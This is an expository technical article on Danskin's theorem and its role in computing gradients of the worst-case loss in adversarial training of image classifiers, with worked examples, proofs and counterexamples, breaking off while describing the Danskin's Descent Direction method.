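# Danskin's theorem and first-order approximations of the adversarial training loss

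## The worst-case training loss and the question of its gradient

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, to keep their answers when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Ordinary models often fail under such changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and shifted each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction that increased the model's loss. A simple linear classifier then misread 99.9% of the digits, though a person could still read them easily. Adversarial training lowers the largest loss that any allowed change can cause. Gradient descent needs the derivative of that largest loss, which is not obvious because computing the loss itself requires a search for the worst change.

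The list θ contains a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model with weights θ does on input x when the correct label is y. On an unaltered input, this is called the clean loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a neural network, computes the weight gradient ∇θL, which has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small distance against this gradient, θ ← θ − η∇θL, where η is the step size, over many training examples.

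The same algorithm can differentiate the loss with respect to x, which gives the input gradient ∇xL, with one entry per pixel or other input coordinate. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) compare training, which changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed data, with an attack, which changes the input to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed.

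### The budget and the robust loss

An attacker who can change the input without limit can replace a picture of a pig with a picture of an airliner, and a classifier should then change its label. Robustness is therefore defined for a limited set of changes. The perturbation set S contains every change δ that the attacker may add to x. In most work, S consists of all δ whose norm, a measure of the vector's size, is at most a budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1 at once. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 allows far less, because the Euclidean length of the whole change can be at most 0.1. Neither set matches human perception closely, but Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the norm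 ball is still useful because it makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

With S fixed, the robust loss is the largest loss the attacker can reach:

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x+δ, y)

The search for the worst δ is the inner maximization, and a δ that attains the largest loss is an inner maximizer, δ*. Training minimizes the average of φ over the training examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based their method on this min-max problem. They valued its guarantee that if φ is small at an example, the loss stays small under every allowed perturbation of that example, including perturbations no one has thought of yet. The order of the two operations matters because the attacker moves second and knows the weights.

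Random noise inside S is a poor substitute for the perturbation that maximizes the loss. Noise with mean zero has, on average, no component along the input gradient, so it often leaves the loss unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with maxout networks. A network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training with random noise of the same size gave similar error rates, 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on attacked inputs lowered the rate to 17.9%.

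When the loss is linear in the input with slope g, a perturbation δ increases the loss by ⟨g, δ⟩, so the attacker chooses the δ in S that maximizes this inner product. The dual norm of g is defined as the largest inner product of g with any vector of norm at most 1, so the attacker's largest gain with budget ε is ε times the dual norm of g. For g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the best δ under the ℓ∞ budget is (0.1, −0.1), with each coordinate at its limit and matching the sign of the slope. The gain is 0.7, which is 0.1 times the ℓ1 norm of g. Under the ℓ2 budget, the best δ is (0.06, −0.08), which points along g, and the gain is 0.5, which is 0.1 times the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 norm is dual to ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is dual to itself. In general, ℓp is dual to ℓq when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

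The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of all the coordinates, which explains why tiny changes to an image's pixels can change a model's score so much. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If a linear score gives each pixel a weight of magnitude 0.05, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can change each pixel's contribution by only 0.005, but the whole score by 3.92.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which applies the ℓ∞ calculation to a network as if its loss were linear in the input. It takes one step, δ = ε·sign(∇xL(θ, x, y)), which moves each pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. This step is the exact worst case for logistic regression, a linear model, but only an approximation for a deep network.

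Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the input gradient after each one:

δ ← Π(δ + α·sign(∇xL(θ, x+δ, y)))

Here Π projects δ to the nearest point of S whenever a step leaves S. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. PGD-k is the attack with k steps, commonly started from a random point of S. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD-7 and tested with PGD-20, under an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

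Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack to measure robustness, combining four attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models. For 13 of them, it cut robust accuracy, the share of test inputs classified correctly under attack, by more than 10%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

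### Attack, then step

Adversarial training alternates between the two kinds of gradient. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* sets out the loop as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example, hold the weights fixed and run an attack such as PGD to find a δ that makes the loss as large as the attack can manage.
3. Compute the weight gradient of the loss at the attacked input x+δ.
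4. Average these gradients over the batch, move the weights one step against the average, and return to the first step with the new weights.

Training computes new perturbations as the weights change, because a perturbation that fooled earlier weights may not fool the current ones. In step 3, though, the computation treats δ as a constant, just as it treats the photograph. The tutorial's code does this explicitly by having its attack function call "detach" on the perturbation it returns, which cuts δ off from any later differentiation.

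It is fair to ask whether that is legitimate. The robust loss depends on θ in two ways, once because the weights process the input and once because the worst perturbation is a function of the weights, δ*(θ). If δ* varies smoothly with θ, the chain rule gives two terms:

∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x+δ*, y) + (∂δ*/∂θ)ᵀ ∇xL(θ, x+δ*, y)

Training computes the first term and ignores the second, though the second does not look negligible at first sight. The input gradient at the worst point is usually not zero, because the attack tends to stop at the edge of S with the loss still rising outward. Computing the second term would mean differentiating through all k steps of the attack.

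In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the sign function has derivative zero everywhere except at zero, where the derivative is undefined, so gradient descent on FGSM inputs cannot let the model "anticipate how the adversary will react" to a change in the weights. They also tried smooth, differentiable perturbations, such as adding a scaled copy of the gradient. These had a weaker regularizing effect, which they thought might be because such perturbations are easier to resist. Mądry and colleagues likewise acknowledged that it is not clear in advance that step 3 moves the weights in a direction that lowers the robust loss.

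The loop works in practice. After ordinary training, the tutorial's small MNIST network misclassified 71% of test digits under PGD with ε = 0.1, compared with 2.8% for the same architecture after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the larger network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under PGD-20 after ordinary training, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% after adversarial training. These results are good evidence that the step is useful, but they cannot show that it follows the true gradient, since a step in only roughly the right direction would also lower the loss.

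### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight θ that outputs θx is small enough to work out by hand. The input is x = 1, the target is y = 2, the loss is the squared error, and the attacker may add any δ with |δ| ≤ 0.1 to the input. The clean loss is (θ − 2)², which is zero at θ = 2, and the attacked loss is (θ(1+δ) − 2)².

To find the worst case, split the error into the part the model makes by itself and the part the attacker adds:

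θ(1+δ) − 2 = (θ − 2) + θδ

The added part, θδ, can be anything between −0.1|θ| and 0.1|θ|. The attacker does most damage by giving it the same sign as θ − 2 and the largest possible size, so that the two parts add up. Hence

φ(θ) = (|θ − 2| + 0.1|θ|)²

| θ | Clean loss | Worst δ | Robust loss φ(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | any | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.4225 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.1 or +0.1 | 0.04 |
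| 2.5 | 0.25 | +0.1 | 0.5625 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.1 | 1.69 |

The graph of φ is a valley that lies on or above the clean parabola everywhere and touches it only at θ = 0, where the model multiplies its input by nothing and the attacker is powerless. The right wall is steeper than the left, since a larger weight magnifies the perturbation more. At the bottom, where the clean parabola is flat, φ comes to a point at height 0.04. To the left of θ = 2 the worst perturbation is −0.1 and φ equals (2 − 0.9θ)²; to the right it is +0.1 and φ equals (1.1θ − 2)². As θ approaches 2 the slope tends to −0.36 from the left and to +0.44 from the right, so φ has a kink there and no derivative. (A milder kink sits at θ = 0, where the slope goes from −4.4 to −3.6.)

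For each fixed δ, the loss is a smooth parabola in θ. The kink comes only from taking the maximum, where the parabolas for δ = −0.1 and δ = +0.1 cross. As θ passes through 2, the worst perturbation δ* jumps from one end of its range to the other, so the second term of the chain rule, which needs the derivative of δ*, is undefined there. Training cannot avoid the kink, because it is the minimum of the robust loss.

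For linear models with squared loss, the same formula holds with any number of weights. The worst-case loss on an example is the square of a sum: the absolute value of the clean error plus ε times the dual norm of the weight vector. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) states this result for the ℓp norms, and *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) proves it for general norms. This loss is convex in the weights, so every local minimum is global. The worst-case loss of a deep network is not convex in the weights and has no such closed form, so the inner maximization must be done by search.

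This report covers two ways to handle the maximum. The first is an exact rule, Danskin's theorem, which gives conditions under which the weight gradient at the worst perturbation is the gradient of φ, so the missing term can be ignored. The second is an approximation for small ε that replaces the loss inside S with its linear approximation. The dual norm gives the maximum of that linear function, so the robust loss becomes the clean loss plus ε times a norm of the input gradient, and no search is needed.

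## Danskin's theorem: the gradient at the worst perturbation

Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring the second term of the chain rule during adversarial training. When the loss is smooth enough and one perturbation is worse than all the others, the gradient of the robust loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights, evaluated at that perturbation. Danskin developed the result in the 1960s for missile defence problems.

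### The statement

Fix one training example and write F(θ, δ) for L(θ, x+δ, y), the loss when the attacker adds δ. The robust loss is then φ(θ) = max over δ in S of F(θ, δ). Let S*(θ) be the set of inner maximizers at θ, which may hold one perturbation or many. The theorem has four hypotheses:

- The perturbation set S is compact. In Euclidean space this means that S is bounded and contains its own boundary, as every norm ball ‖δ‖ ≤ ε does.
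- The loss F is continuous.
- For each fixed δ in S, F is differentiable in θ.
- The weight gradient ∇θF(θ, δ) is jointly continuous, so it changes only slightly when θ and δ both change slightly.

Under these hypotheses φ is locally Lipschitz: near any θ there is a constant K such that moving the weights a distance d changes φ by at most K·d. The robust loss therefore has no jumps. It also has a directional derivative along every direction h, meaning that (φ(θ+th) − φ(θ))/t has a limit as t shrinks to zero from above. That limit is

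φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of ⟨h, ∇θF(θ, δ)⟩

When the weights start to move along h, the loss at each fixed perturbation changes at some rate. The robust loss changes at the largest of these rates among the perturbations that are worst at the current weights. Perturbations whose loss is even slightly below the maximum do not affect this rate.

If S*(θ) contains a single perturbation δ*, the formula reduces to φ′(θ; h) = ⟨h, ∇θF(θ, δ*)⟩. In that case φ is differentiable at θ, and

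∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x+δ*, y)

The right-hand side is what the training loop computes when it treats δ as a constant.

φ can be differentiable even when the maximizer isn't unique. In *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026), the theorem states that φ is differentiable whenever all the maximizers have the same weight gradient. For example, if a classifier crops the border off every image before the first layer, the attacker can change the border pixels in any way the budget allows, so the worst perturbation is never unique. But perturbations that differ only on the border produce the same activations and the same weight gradient, so these ties don't prevent φ from being differentiable.

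The theorem concerns one example, but it extends to the average over many examples that training minimizes, because each example has its own perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the gradient of the summed worst-case losses is the sum of the weight gradients, each taken at its own example's worst perturbation.

### The proof

For a fixed θ and direction h, the proof bounds the difference quotient (φ(θ+th) − φ(θ))/t above and below by quantities that converge to the same limit as t → 0⁺.

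**Lower bound.** Take any maximizer δ* at the old weights θ and keep it while the weights move. At the new weights δ* may no longer be the worst perturbation, but it is still allowed, so φ(θ+th) ≥ F(θ+th, δ*). At the old weights φ(θ) = F(θ, δ*). Subtracting and dividing by t gives

(φ(θ+th) − φ(θ))/t ≥ (F(θ+th, δ*) − F(θ, δ*))/t

As t shrinks to 0, the right-hand side tends to ⟨h, ∇θF(θ, δ*)⟩. This holds for every old maximizer δ*, so in the limit the quotient is at least the largest of these inner products.

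**Upper bound.** Now follow the maximizers at the new weights. Choose step sizes t₁, t₂, … that shrink to zero and along which the quotient approaches its largest possible limiting value. Let δₙ be a maximizer at θ+tₙh. Then φ(θ+tₙh) = F(θ+tₙh, δₙ), while φ(θ) ≥ F(θ, δₙ), because δₙ was already available to the attacker at the old weights. Hence

(φ(θ+tₙh) − φ(θ))/tₙ ≤ (F(θ+tₙh, δₙ) − F(θ, δₙ))/tₙ = ⟨h, ∇θF(θ+sₙh, δₙ)⟩

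for some sₙ between 0 and tₙ, by the mean value theorem. Because S is compact, some subsequence of the δₙ converges to a perturbation δ̄ in S. This δ̄ is a maximizer at θ: for every other δ we have F(θ+tₙh, δₙ) ≥ F(θ+tₙh, δ), and since F is continuous the inequality survives in the limit as F(θ, δ̄) ≥ F(θ, δ). Joint continuity of the weight gradient then carries the right-hand side of the bound to ⟨h, ∇θF(θ, δ̄)⟩, which is no larger than the maximum over S*(θ). The two bounds coincide, which proves the formula.

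The maximum of F over δ is also locally Lipschitz in the weights. The weight gradient is jointly continuous, so its length is at most some constant K over a small closed ball of weights and all of S. For each fixed δ, moving the weights a distance d within the ball changes F by at most K·d, so the maximum over δ also changes by at most K·d. When the directional derivative is linear in h, as it is with a single maximizer, the Lipschitz property implies that the maximum has an ordinary gradient.

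The proof of the upper bound is not constructive, because compactness guarantees that a convergent subsequence exists but gives no way to compute it. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) notes that the classical proofs rely heavily on this kind of argument, and proves a version of the theorem that works directly with sets of approximate optimizers.

### What goes wrong without each hypothesis

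The lower bound requires only a maximizer at θ and a derivative in θ at that maximizer. Compactness and joint continuity are needed only for the upper bound, where they ensure that the maximum loss does not grow faster, to first order, than the derivatives at the maximizers for θ allow. Small examples show that both conditions are necessary.

Danskin's theorem can fail if the perturbation set S is not compact. For example, an attacker might choose from infinitely many perturbations numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where perturbation 0 gives loss 0 at every θ and perturbation n ≥ 1 gives loss θ − 1/n. At θ = 0 the only maximizer is perturbation 0, whose weight gradient is 0, so the formula predicts that φ is flat there. But at θ = 0.01, perturbation 1000 gives loss 0.009, and perturbations with higher numbers give losses arbitrarily close to 0.01. To the right of zero, φ(θ) = θ, with slope 1, where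 φ is a least upper bound that no perturbation reaches. The second half of the proof fails because the near-maximizers have ever higher numbers and do not converge to any point in S.

Joint continuity can fail even when S is as simple as the interval from 0 to 1. Let

F(θ, δ) = θ²δ/(θ² + δ²), with F(0, 0) = 0

This function is continuous, and for each fixed δ it is differentiable in θ. At θ = 0 the loss is 0 for every δ, so every perturbation is a maximizer. The weight gradient is 0 at all of them, so the formula again gives slope 0. But for small nonzero θ the attacker's best choice is δ = |θ|, which gives φ(θ) = |θ|/2. This has a kink at zero, with slope −1/2 on the left and +1/2 on the right. The weight gradient equals 1/2 at every point with δ = θ > 0, however close to the origin, but is 0 at the origin.

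The most obvious requirement is that the loss be differentiable in θ. If S contains only δ = 0, the attacker can do nothing, so φ is the clean loss, including any kinks it has. Networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of 0 and their input, have such kinks, and this form of the theorem does not apply at those points.

Mądry and colleagues state the theorem without requiring F itself to be continuous. Taken literally, their version allows a loss that equals δ for δ below 1 and drops to 0 at δ = 1, whatever the weights. Its weight gradient is 0 everywhere and therefore continuous, but the loss has no maximizer on the interval from 0 to 1. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021) includes the missing condition. The omission does not matter in adversarial training, because the usual network layers and losses are continuous.

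### Why the movement of δ* adds nothing

The proof never differentiates δ*, so it doesn't show how the second term of the chain rule vanishes when δ* varies smoothly with θ. For the weight θᵢ, that term is ⟨∂δ*/∂θᵢ, ∇xL(θ, x+δ*, y)⟩, the inner product of the worst perturbation's derivative with the input gradient.

If δ* lies in the interior of S, the input gradient there is zero, as at any interior maximum of a smooth function. The product of this gradient and the derivative of δ* with respect to the model parameters is therefore zero, however large that derivative is.

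On the boundary the input gradient is usually not zero, but δ* can move only along the boundary, and the input gradient has no component in that direction. For the ℓ2 ball, the first-order optimality condition at a boundary maximizer is

∇xL(θ, x+δ*, y) = λδ*, with λ ≥ 0

The input gradient at δ* points straight outward, so it equals λδ* for some λ ≥ 0; otherwise the attacker could raise the loss by moving along the sphere. While δ* stays on the sphere, ‖δ*‖² = ε² for all nearby weights, and differentiating gives ⟨∂δ*/∂θᵢ, δ*⟩ = 0. The second term is therefore λ times zero. For the ℓ∞ ball, the same argument works one coordinate at a time. If a coordinate is strictly inside its range, the loss has zero slope in that coordinate. If it is at ±ε and the slope is nonzero, it stays at that limit when the weights change slightly, so its derivative with respect to θᵢ is zero. Either way, the coordinate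 contributes nothing to the second term.

The attacker's gain from readjusting the perturbation is only second order in the weight change. We can see this in the earlier linear loss, with slope (3, −4) and worst ℓ2 perturbation (0.06, −0.08), by treating the two slopes as weights and increasing the first one.

| Increase in the first weight | Rise in loss with δ held fixed | Extra rise when the attacker readjusts |
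|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.000063 |
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.00000064 |

When the weight change shrinks tenfold, the main effect shrinks tenfold and the attacker's extra gain shrinks about a hundredfold. The derivative therefore includes only the main effect, which shrinks in proportion to the weight change. Mądry and colleagues explain the theorem by saying that φ is locally the same function as the loss at the fixed worst perturbation. The last column shows that this is slightly too strong, since the two functions can differ everywhere except at θ and still have the same slope at θ.

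An interior maximizer appears in a formula that classifiers use constantly. The function log(e^u₁ + … + e^u_M) turns up in the cross-entropy loss, where u is the list of a model's scores for M classes. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) writes it as a maximum over all probability vectors π, that is, lists of M non-negative numbers that sum to 1:

log(e^u₁ + … + e^u_M) = max over π of [⟨u, π⟩ − Σ πⱼ log πⱼ]

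Here the scores u correspond to the weights and π to the perturbation. With two scores, u = (log 3, 0), the maximizer is π = (0.75, 0.25) and the maximum is log 4. By Danskin's theorem, we can find the gradient in u by holding π fixed and differentiating ⟨u, π⟩, which gives π. Differentiating the left-hand side directly gives e^uⱼ divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is also (0.75, 0.25). The best π changes whenever the difference between the scores changes, but this adds no extra term to the gradient.

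This argument depends on δ* being a maximizer. Training can ignore how δ* changes with the weights because δ* is the exact worst case. If a perturbation varies smoothly with the weights but falls short of the maximum, the second term may not vanish. The scaled gradients that Goodfellow and colleagues tried can fall short in this way on a deep network.

Economists call this result the envelope theorem. Suppose a firm sells at price p and chooses its output q to maximize the profit p·q − q²/2. At a price of 10, it produces 10 units and earns 50. If the price rises to 10.1 and the firm keeps its output at 10, it earns 51. If it adjusts its output to 10.1, it earns 51.005. To first order, the increase in profit is the current output times the price rise, and the firm's change in output can be ignored.

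Danskin's theorem is an envelope theorem. If F(θ, δ) is plotted against θ for each fixed δ, the graph of φ is the upper envelope of the resulting curves. At each θ, it touches the curve of the worst perturbation there, and it never goes below that curve. Two smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same tangent at that point. In any number of dimensions, φ(θ) − F(θ, δ*), with δ* held fixed, is never negative and equals zero at the touching point, so if it has a gradient there, that gradient is zero. This argument does not require compactness. Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal showed in 2002 that, for arbitrary choice sets, the gradient of φ wherever it is differentiable is the weight gradient at any maximizer. Danskin's hypotheses also guarantee that directional derivatives exist everywhere and give a formula for them where φ is not differentiable.

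### The one-weight model at θ = 1

In the one-weight model, the worst perturbation at θ = 1 is −0.1 and the robust loss is 1.21. The opposite perturbation gives only (1.1 − 2)² = 0.81, so δ* = −0.1 is the unique maximizer. Holding it fixed and differentiating (θ(1+δ) − 2)² in θ gives

2(θ(1+δ*) − 2)(1+δ*) = 2 × (−1.1) × 0.9 = −1.98

For comparison, the clean gradient at θ = 1 is −2.

Differentiating φ directly confirms this. Between θ = 0 and θ = 2, φ(θ) = (2 − 0.9θ)², whose derivative is −1.8(2 − 0.9θ). At θ = 1 the derivative is −1.8 × 1.1 = −1.98. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves θ to 1.198 and lowers the robust loss from 1.21 to about 0.85.

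The input gradient at the attacked point is 2 × (−1.1) × 1 = −2.2, so a larger budget would let the attacker increase the loss further. But δ* stays at −0.1 for every θ between 0 and 2, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero, which makes the second term of the chain rule zero.

At θ = 1, the harmless perturbation δ = +0.1 happens to give the same weight gradient as the worst perturbation, −1.98, so this check alone cannot detect use of the wrong perturbation. At θ = 1.5, the worst perturbation is still δ = −0.1 and gives −1.17, while δ = +0.1 gives −0.77. The derivative of φ there is −1.8 × 0.65 = −1.17, which matches the gradient at the worst perturbation.

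### Convex losses and the convex hull

When F is convex in θ for every fixed δ, φ is convex too, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. This covers linear models with squared or logistic loss, though not deep networks. A convex function has at least one subgradient at every point, even at a kink: a subgradient is the slope of a linear function that touches it there and lies nowhere above it. The set of all subgradients at θ is the subdifferential ∂φ(θ). Under Danskin's hypotheses,

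∂φ(θ) = convex hull of { ∇θF(θ, δ) : δ in S*(θ) }

The convex hull of a set contains its points and all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

Half of the formula follows directly. If δ* is a maximizer at θ, then for any other weights θ′

φ(θ′) ≥ F(θ′, δ*) ≥ F(θ, δ*) + ⟨∇θF(θ, δ*), θ′ − θ⟩ = φ(θ) + ⟨∇θF(θ, δ*), θ′ − θ⟩

The middle inequality holds by convexity, so the weight gradient at any maximizer is a subgradient of φ, and so is any average of these gradients. Conversely, every subgradient is such an average. By a standard result, the directional derivative of a convex function along h is the maximum of ⟨p, h⟩ over its subgradients p. Danskin's formula gives the same derivative as the maximum of ⟨p, h⟩ over the weight gradients p at maximizers. The set of subgradients and the set of averages are therefore equal, because two closed, bounded convex sets with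 the same maximum in every direction are the same set.

At θ = 2 in the one-weight model, both perturbations are worst-case, with weight gradients −0.36 and 0.44, so the subdifferential is the interval from −0.36 to 0.44. φ is convex and this interval contains 0, so θ = 2 is a global minimum. Neither gradient is zero, but the weighted average 0.55 × (−0.36) + 0.45 × 0.44 is. At θ = 0, every perturbation in S is a maximizer, and the weight gradients −4(1+δ) fill the interval from −4.4 to −3.6, which is the subdifferential. This interval excludes 0, so φ decreases as θ increases from 0.

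With a single maximizer, the convex case needs weaker assumptions. The version in *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance*, which follows a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas, assumes that S is compact, that F is continuous and convex in θ, and that F is differentiable at θ for the maximizing δ. It requires nothing of the weight gradients at other perturbations. The difficulty is showing that the maximizer is unique. An objective that is strictly concave in δ over a convex S has at most one maximizer. *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (2023) uses the analogous condition for a minimum, strong convexity. The loss of a deep network is not concave in its input, so this condition cannot guarantee a unique maximizer in adversarial training.

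### From missile defence to adversarial training

Danskin met his first problem of this type around 1951 at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. One side distributes anti-missile defences among its cities, and the other side observes the distribution before aiming its missiles. The defender wants to maximize the value that survives the best possible attack. *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems* (Danskin, 1967) gives the American nuclear missile systems Minuteman and Polaris as cases where such problems arise, because systems of that size cannot be concealed from an opponent. Adversarial training has the same structure with the signs reversed, since its defender minimizes a loss instead of maximizing a value.

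Danskin had already set out the theory in his 1966 article. In its abstract he stressed that these problems "are not games in the usual sense", because the second player acts with full knowledge of the first player's choice. He wrote that he needed a new kind of derivative, the directional derivative, to handle them, and he used it to find criteria for a long-unsolved military allocation problem. In *The directional derivative*, the third chapter of the book, Danskin (1967) let the second player choose from any compact topological space, a setting more general than Euclidean space. He told readers they could think of closed, bounded Euclidean sets instead, since all his applications used those.

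Bertsekas studied control problems in which the engineer knows only that a disturbance lies in some set. His 1971 MIT doctoral thesis, *Control of uncertain systems with a set-membership description of the uncertainty*, replaced the requirement that F be differentiable in θ with the assumption that F is convex in θ. The subdifferential of φ is then the convex hull of all the subgradients of F at all the maximizers. His later textbook *Nonlinear Programming* became a common reference for the convex version. Bernhard and Rapaport proved a more general theorem in 1995. According to *Bayesian Design Principles*, their theorem lets θ range over a subset of a Banach space, which may be infinite-dimensional, and replaces some of the continuity conditions with semicontinuity.

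Mądry and colleagues brought the theorem to adversarial training in 2017. In an appendix, they stated it and applied it to the loss on a single example, with a norm ball as S. They added a corollary that a step against the weight gradient at any one maximizer lowers the robust loss. The corollary fails when several perturbations tie for the maximum. Latorre and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a step can raise the robust loss, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts. Mądry and colleagues also acknowledged that their networks have kinks and that PGD finds only local maxima. Later work usually cites the theorem in a sentence or two. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* credits Danskin's book with the gradient rule, but concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" because the attack does not solve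 the inner problem exactly.

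## When several perturbations tie: a gradient step that can raise the robust loss

An attack returns one perturbation without showing whether others are equally bad, so adversarial training needs a rule that works for any maximizer the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues added such a rule to Danskin's theorem as Corollary A.2, but it can fail when tied perturbations have different weight gradients. According to the corollary, if δ̄ is an inner maximizer and the weight gradient there is not zero, then −∇θL(θ, x+δ̄, y) is a descent direction for φ, meaning that φ falls for every small enough step in that direction.

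### The gap in the proof

Write h for the weight gradient at the chosen maximizer, h = ∇θL(θ, x+δ̄, y). The proof runs as follows:

1. By Danskin's formula, φ changes along h at the rate φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of ⟨h, ∇θL(θ, x+δ, y)⟩.
2. Since δ̄ belongs to S*(θ), this maximum is at least the term for δ̄, which is ⟨h, h⟩ = ‖h‖².
3. Since h is not zero, φ′(θ; h) is positive, so φ rises along h.
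4. Therefore φ falls along −h.

The first three steps are correct. The fourth assumes that φ′(θ; −h) = −φ′(θ; h), which holds for a differentiable function but not in general for the one-sided derivative in Danskin's theorem. The derivative along h carries no information about the opposite direction. For −h the maximum over the tied perturbations has to be taken again:

φ′(θ; −h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of ⟨−h, ∇θL(θ, x+δ, y)⟩ = −min over δ in S*(θ) of ⟨h, ∇θL(θ, x+δ, y)⟩

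A step along −h therefore lowers φ, to first order, only if the smallest of the inner products is positive, but the proof shows only that the largest is positive. When all the maximizers share one weight gradient, the inner products are equal and the corollary holds. Otherwise, some tied perturbation may have a gradient whose inner product with h is negative, and a step along −h that lowers the loss at δ̄ then raises it at that perturbation.

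The same argument is valid for a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) applies Danskin's theorem to the smallest loss over a compact set of inputs, where the derivative along −h is a minimum over the tied inputs and so is at most −‖h‖². The minimum of several curves lies on or below each of them, so lowering a curve that attains the minimum also lowers the minimum. The maximum lies on or above each curve, so when two curves tie and a step lowers one, the other can still rise and raise the maximum.

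### A kink at the minimum

In the one-weight model, two perturbations tie at θ = 2, and their weight gradients are 0.44 and −0.36. Let h = 0.44. Along h, the loss rises at the rate 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.1936, as shown in the proof. Along −h, the two gradients give −0.44 × 0.44 = −0.1936 and −0.44 × −0.36 = 0.1584. The loss changes at the larger of these rates, so it rises along −h too.

With a learning rate of 0.1, a step against the gradient 0.44 moves θ to 1.956, and a step against the gradient −0.36 moves it to 2.036. Both steps raise the robust loss from 0.04 to 0.0574. Any smaller learning rate also raises the loss, by a smaller amount.

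The lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023) use an even simpler case, the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1, which is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ in this range attains the maximum. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is 1, and a step in the direction −1 increases |θ| from zero.

One could call these examples harmless because both kinks are global minima, where no direction lowers the loss and any fixed rule that keeps moving must raise it. A stronger counterexample needs a point where the loss can still fall.

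### A kink where descent is possible

Suppose a model has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and an attacker can choose between two perturbations, A and B. Near the origin, the loss is 1 + θ₁ under A and 1 − 2θ₁ + θ₂ under B. At the origin, both losses equal 1, and their weight gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). Every step in the table uses a learning rate of 0.1.

| Step against | New weights | Loss under A | Loss under B | Robust loss |
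|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the gradient at A | (−0.1, 0) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| (−2, 1), the gradient at B | (0.2, −0.1) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| (−0.5, 0.5), their plain average | (0.05, −0.05) | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | (−0.01, −0.03) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Whichever perturbation the attack returns, the training step raises the robust loss by a fifth. Shrinking the learning rate doesn't help, because either step raises the loss by 2η at learning rate η. Averaging the two gradients equally isn't enough either. The step in the last row follows a direction that lowers both losses at once.

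The shortest vector in the convex hull of the two gradients is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3). Every point in the hull has the form λ(1, 0) + (1−λ)(−2, 1) = (3λ−2, 1−λ), and its squared length, (3λ−2)² + (1−λ)², is smallest at λ = 0.7.

In general, the direction of steepest descent is −p*, where p* is the shortest vector in the hull. Any other vector p in the hull satisfies ⟨p*, p⟩ ≥ ‖p*‖², because otherwise moving a little from p* towards p would give a shorter vector that is still in the hull. So along −p*, scaled to length 1, the loss at every tied perturbation falls at a rate of at least ‖p*‖. No other direction makes φ fall faster, because the rate of change of φ along a unit vector d is the largest value of ⟨d, p⟩ over the hull, which is at least ⟨d, p*⟩ ≥ −‖p*‖. When p* is zero, as at θ = 2 in the one-weight model, φ has no direction of first-order descent.

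### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the rise in loss can occur at any learning rate. They also turned the shortest-vector rule into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* describes it in an appendix. For each batch of K training examples, the method does the following:

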